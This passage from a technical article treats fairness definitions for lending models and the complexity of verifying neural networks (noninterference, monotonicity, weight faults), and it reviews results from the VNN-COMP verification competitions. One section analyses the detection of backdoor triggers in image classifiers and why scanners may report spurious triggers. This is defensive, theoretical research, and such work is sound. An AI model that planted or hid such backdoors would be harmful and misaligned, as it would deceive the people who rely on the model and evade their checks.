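Demographic parity requires that each group have the same approval rate. Treating similar applicants alike guarantees this only if the groups themselves are similar. Dwork and colleagues make this precise with the Earthmover distance, which is the smallest average distance that the members of one group must be moved to make it match the other. With $d$ equal to the income difference divided by 100, raising every woman's income by 10 makes the groups match, so the distance is 0.1. Individual fairness then allows approval rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points. A bank whose approval probability equals income divided by 100 reaches this limit, with average rates of 45 per cent for men and 35 per cent for women. If the pay gap were 30, the permitted difference would be 30 points, so individual fairness permits larger differences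 in approval rates when the groups are more unequal.

Demographic parity doesn't protect individuals either. A bank could approve half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants but deliberately choose the women least likely to repay, then cite their defaults as a reason to lend to fewer women. Dwork and colleagues list this among the practices their condition prevents. They also show how to impose parity while treating similar people as similarly as possible.

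Researchers dispute how far counterfactual fairness differs from parity, as the titles *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) suggest. A deterministic, counterfactually fair decision depends only on the background variables, so if these have the same distribution in both groups, the approval rates must be equal. But equal approval rates don't guarantee counterfactual fairness. Under model 2, where women earn 30 or 50 and men 60 or 40, the threshold of 45 approves half of each group, yet changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision.

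## The worst-case cost of checking neural networks

Tools that compare two copies of a network often run out of time, even on networks with a few thousand units. Complexity theory helps to explain how much a better algorithm could improve this. Three kinds of problem matter here:

- coNP contains the problems for which a short certificate can prove a "no", such as a pair of inputs that violates a requirement.
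- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions that combine one "there is" with one "for all", such as whether some setting of a few switches makes a condition hold for every setting of the others.
- The existential theory of the reals asks whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it efficiently. Most researchers believe that no algorithm solves a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time on every input.

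### A ReLU network as a formula

Wurm classifies requirements by first translating the network into a formula. A ReLU unit that receives the sum $z$ and outputs $y$ becomes

$$(z\ge 0\land y=z)\ \lor\ (z<0\land y=0).$$

The sum $z$ adds up earlier values, each multiplied by a fixed weight, so the formula never multiplies two unknowns. Logicians call the language of such formulas real addition. The formula for the whole network joins the formulas for its units with "and", so its length grows in proportion to the network's size.

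Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that the quantifiers in front of such a formula bound the complexity of deciding it. With only "for all", the problem is in coNP. One switch between "for all" and "there is" puts it at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each further switch adds one level. In HyperLTL model checking, a further switch can increase the complexity exponentially.

For a network $N$ with public inputs $P$, noninterference is

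$$\forall x,x':\ x_P=x'_P\Rightarrow N(x)=N(x').$$

Noninterference has only "for all" quantifiers, so checking it is in coNP. The certificate for a violation lists which units are active in each of the two copies of the network. With those fixed, both copies are linear, and linear programming can find two inputs that expose the leak.

The clinic's urgency score is $N(a,b)=\max(0,a+b)+\max(0,a-b)$. If $a$ is public and $b$ is secret, the score violates noninterference, because the inputs (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) give 1 and 1.5. Both units are active in the first copy, but only the first unit is active in the second. A few tests could easily miss the violation, because the score is $2a$ whenever $b$ lies between $-a$ and $a$.

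### From noninterference to equivalence, and from logic to networks

Wurm reduces noninterference to the question of whether two networks compute the same function. Let $p$ be the public input and $s$ and $s'$ two possible secrets, and define

$$N_1(p,s,s')=N(p,s),\qquad N_2(p,s,s')=N(p,s').$$

$N$ satisfies noninterference exactly when $N_1$ and $N_2$ agree on every input. They disagree in the example, where the input (0.5, 0, 1) makes $N_1$ output 1 and $N_2$ output 1.5. A tool that decides equivalence can therefore decide noninterference once someone writes the code that duplicates the network.

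To show that noninterference is also coNP-hard, Wurm starts from a Boolean formula made of $m$ clauses and asks whether it is unsatisfiable, which is a standard coNP-complete problem. The reduction turns the formula into a network:

1. Each variable becomes an input, where values above ½ lean towards true and values below ½ towards false. ReLU units convert the input into two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the variable and one for its negation. At exactly ½, both are 0.
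2. Each clause adds the numbers for its parts and cuts the sum off at 1.
3. The network adds up the clauses and outputs $\max(0,\ \mathrm{total}-(m-1))$.

If every input is 0 or 1, the total is the number of true clauses. Rounding other inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the total. The network therefore outputs 1 for an assignment that makes every clause true, and it always outputs 0 if no such assignment exists.

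For example, "$p$ or $q$" and "not $p$" are both true when $p=0$ and $q=1$, so the output is $\max(0,2-1)=1$. When both inputs are ½, the output is 0. If we add the clause "not $q$", at most two of the three clauses can be true, and the output is 0 everywhere.

If every input is secret, noninterference requires the output to be constant, which happens exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast algorithm for checking noninterference would therefore give a fast algorithm for checking unsatisfiability.

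Small additions to this network prove the same for two other requirements. Call its output $g(z)$ and add an input $t$ between 0 and 1:

- For monotonicity, let the new network output $\max(0,g(z)-t)$. If $g$ is always 0, so is the output. If $g(z)=1$ for some $z$, raising $t$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.
- For the attribute-swap form of counterfactual fairness (dependency fairness in the terms used here), Wurm treats $t$ as the protected attribute. He builds a classifier for which replacing $t$ by $1-t$ changes some decision exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

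Both requirements compare two copies using only "for all", so they are also coNP-complete. The paper is a September 2026 preprint, and Wurm reports that a language model helped draft its arguments and that he checked every proof. These particular proofs are short enough to check by hand.

Wurm cites a 2026 result by Soltanalian which suggests that hardness is not limited to a few contrived networks. Even if small random noise changes every weight of a hard network, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

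### What makes a check harder

A backdoored network assigns an attacker's chosen class to any image that carries a particular patch, called a trigger. Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether *there is* a patch such that *all* images carrying it get that class. Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when each pixel of the patch comes from a finite list of values. So no complete method can find triggers with only polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier unless the hierarchy collapses, which most researchers consider unlikely.

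Wurm's definition differs from the everyday idea of a backdoor. A network that always outputs the target class has a trigger under this definition, but a patch that works on 99 per cent of images does not count as a trigger.

The finite list matters for the proof because, if a patch value may be ½, the network treats both "$p$" and "not $p$" as false, which no true-or-false assignment can do. Wurm suggests this might explain why scanners that search over continuous values report triggers nobody planted. But in his example an ordinary pixel value of 128/255 works almost as well as ½, and a patch with that value would be a genuine trigger. The example therefore explains false reports only when the permitted values are very coarse, such as black and white.

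Questions about faulty weights are harder in a different way. Suppose the clinic wants to know whether small memory errors in the weights could make the network give an unsafe output. The weights are then unknown, so for a chain of two units that computes $w_2w_1x$, the formula multiplies unknowns and is no longer in real addition. Wurm proves that the question is complete for the existential theory of the reals, even for networks without ReLU units. With fixed weights, verifying a network without ReLU units takes only polynomial time. Tightening the tolerance on the weights doesn't make the question easier. The proof needs some stored weights to be used in two places, as in convolutional networks, and Wurm leaves open the case where each weight is used once.

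Networks with smooth activation functions also can't be expressed in the theory of real addition. For the usual sigmoid-shaped functions, Wurm argues that checking monotonicity or dependency fairness is at least as hard as showing that a polynomial system has no real solution. The coNP bound doesn't cover language models either, because their attention steps multiply values that each depend on the input.

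All these results assume exact real numbers. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) studies networks that compute with a limited number of bits. If the requirement consists of linear inequalities, searching for a violation is still in NP, so accounting for rounding doesn't raise the complexity class. If the requirement can refer to individual bits, the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with a bounded exponent. It may be harder for general floating-point numbers.

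### Does a tolerance cost another quantifier?

Wurm calls exact noninterference "the wrong specification for a trained model". If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will probably use it a little, and then it fails the requirement by a margin too small to matter. He prefers what he calls output indistinguishability. For two groups of inputs $A_1$ and $A_2$, such as patients with and without diabetes, it requires

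$$\forall x\in A_1\ \exists x'\in A_2:\ |N(x)-N(x')|\le\delta,$$

and the same with the groups exchanged. This formula switches quantifiers once, so Wurm concludes that the requirement people want costs one more alternation than the one they can easily check. He proves only that the problem is no harder than the second level and conjectures that it is complete.

He is right that a network which receives the secret as an input will rarely satisfy exact noninterference. But a tolerance doesn't need a second kind of quantifier. The clinic could require

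$$\forall x,x':\ x_P=x'_P\Rightarrow|N(x)-N(x')|\le\delta.$$

By Wurm's argument, checking this condition is in coNP. It is also coNP-complete, because the network built from a Boolean formula satisfies the condition with $\delta=½$ exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The global robustness condition in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* has the same form, with "similar inputs" in place of "equal public inputs".

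Wurm lists as an open problem whether any useful requirement between exact noninterference and output indistinguishability stays at the first level. The pairwise tolerance appears to be such a requirement. It follows from exact noninterference, and it implies output indistinguishability when both groups contain the same public inputs.

It also catches leaks that output indistinguishability misses. Suppose $a$ is a public number between 0 and 1, $s$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for everyone else, and the network computes

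$$N(a,s)=\max(0,a-s)+\max(0,s-a).$$

The score is $a$ without diabetes and $1-a$ with it. Each group can produce every score from 0 to 1, so output indistinguishability holds even for $\delta=0$. But a colleague who knows that $a=0.2$ sees either 0.2 or 0.8 and learns the diagnosis. The pairwise tolerance fails for every $\delta$ below 1. Like generalized noninterference, output indistinguishability does not depend on how likely each output is.

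A colleague who knows the model and sees enough decimal places can detect a difference of 0.001, so the pairwise tolerance alone doesn't keep the diagnosis secret. But the clinic can use the tolerance to decide how much noise to add. If $\delta=0.01$, adding Laplace noise with scale 0.1 ensures that the diagnosis changes the probability of any published score by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}\approx1.11$.

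The extra quantifier is harder to avoid when the two groups have no natural pairing. For example, people whose records were in the training data have no obvious counterparts among those whose records weren't.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

Competitions test which networks tools can handle in practice, which worst-case results don't show. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), compares 13 tools on 30 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), covers eight teams and 25 benchmarks. Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. Most requirements, such as local robustness, concern a single run.

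In the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. It proved the requirement in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows the winner's results on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters, at most | Average time limit | Solved |
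|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Boolean formulas turned into networks | 35,000 | 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

When researchers first studied the collision-avoidance problems, some runs took days and others never finished. The Boolean benchmark uses nearly the same construction as Wurm's hardness proof, yet four tools solved every instance. This is consistent with the theorem, because the formulas have at most 100 variables and the theorem concerns how solving time grows as formulas get larger.

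The VGG16 results show that a large network isn't necessarily hard to verify. Some of these problems allow only one pixel to change, and under a small change most ReLU units probably stay either active or inactive, so the network behaves almost linearly. Much smaller networks can be harder. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems from image classifiers trained for robustness, with an average time limit of six minutes. The organisers had deliberately included 18 problems that it had already failed to solve within 1,000 seconds.

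The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. This result needs independent confirmation because ACT gave ten answers marked incorrect on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof. Its creators had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples.

Such claims are hard to confirm, which reflects the definition of coNP. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but requirements that hold are not known to always have short proofs. When tools disagree, the competition requires the tool that reported a violation to provide the input that causes it. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

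The 2026 competition also introduced a file format that can describe several copies of a network, as noninterference requires. Four tools found counterexamples for all 50 problems in a new benchmark of monotonicity on collision-avoidance networks. On a related benchmark of 50 problems, called "isomorphic", α,β-CROWN proved 46 and found counterexamples for the other four. The proposers of this second benchmark had not yet supplied a description.

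These results are far from current language models. VaultGemma, a small language model by current standards, has about 13,000 times as many parameters as the largest transformer in the table. The transformer problems also cover only tiny changes to one image and a single pass through the network. A 100-token reply takes 100 passes, and checking noninterference means comparing two such replies.

Even in the sentence-classification benchmark, the tools verify only a small classifier, not a language model. The classifier's input is 30 numbers that a language model produces from each sentence. Each proof covers a box around the numbers for a sentence and some of its paraphrases, so the numbers for a new paraphrase may fall outside it.
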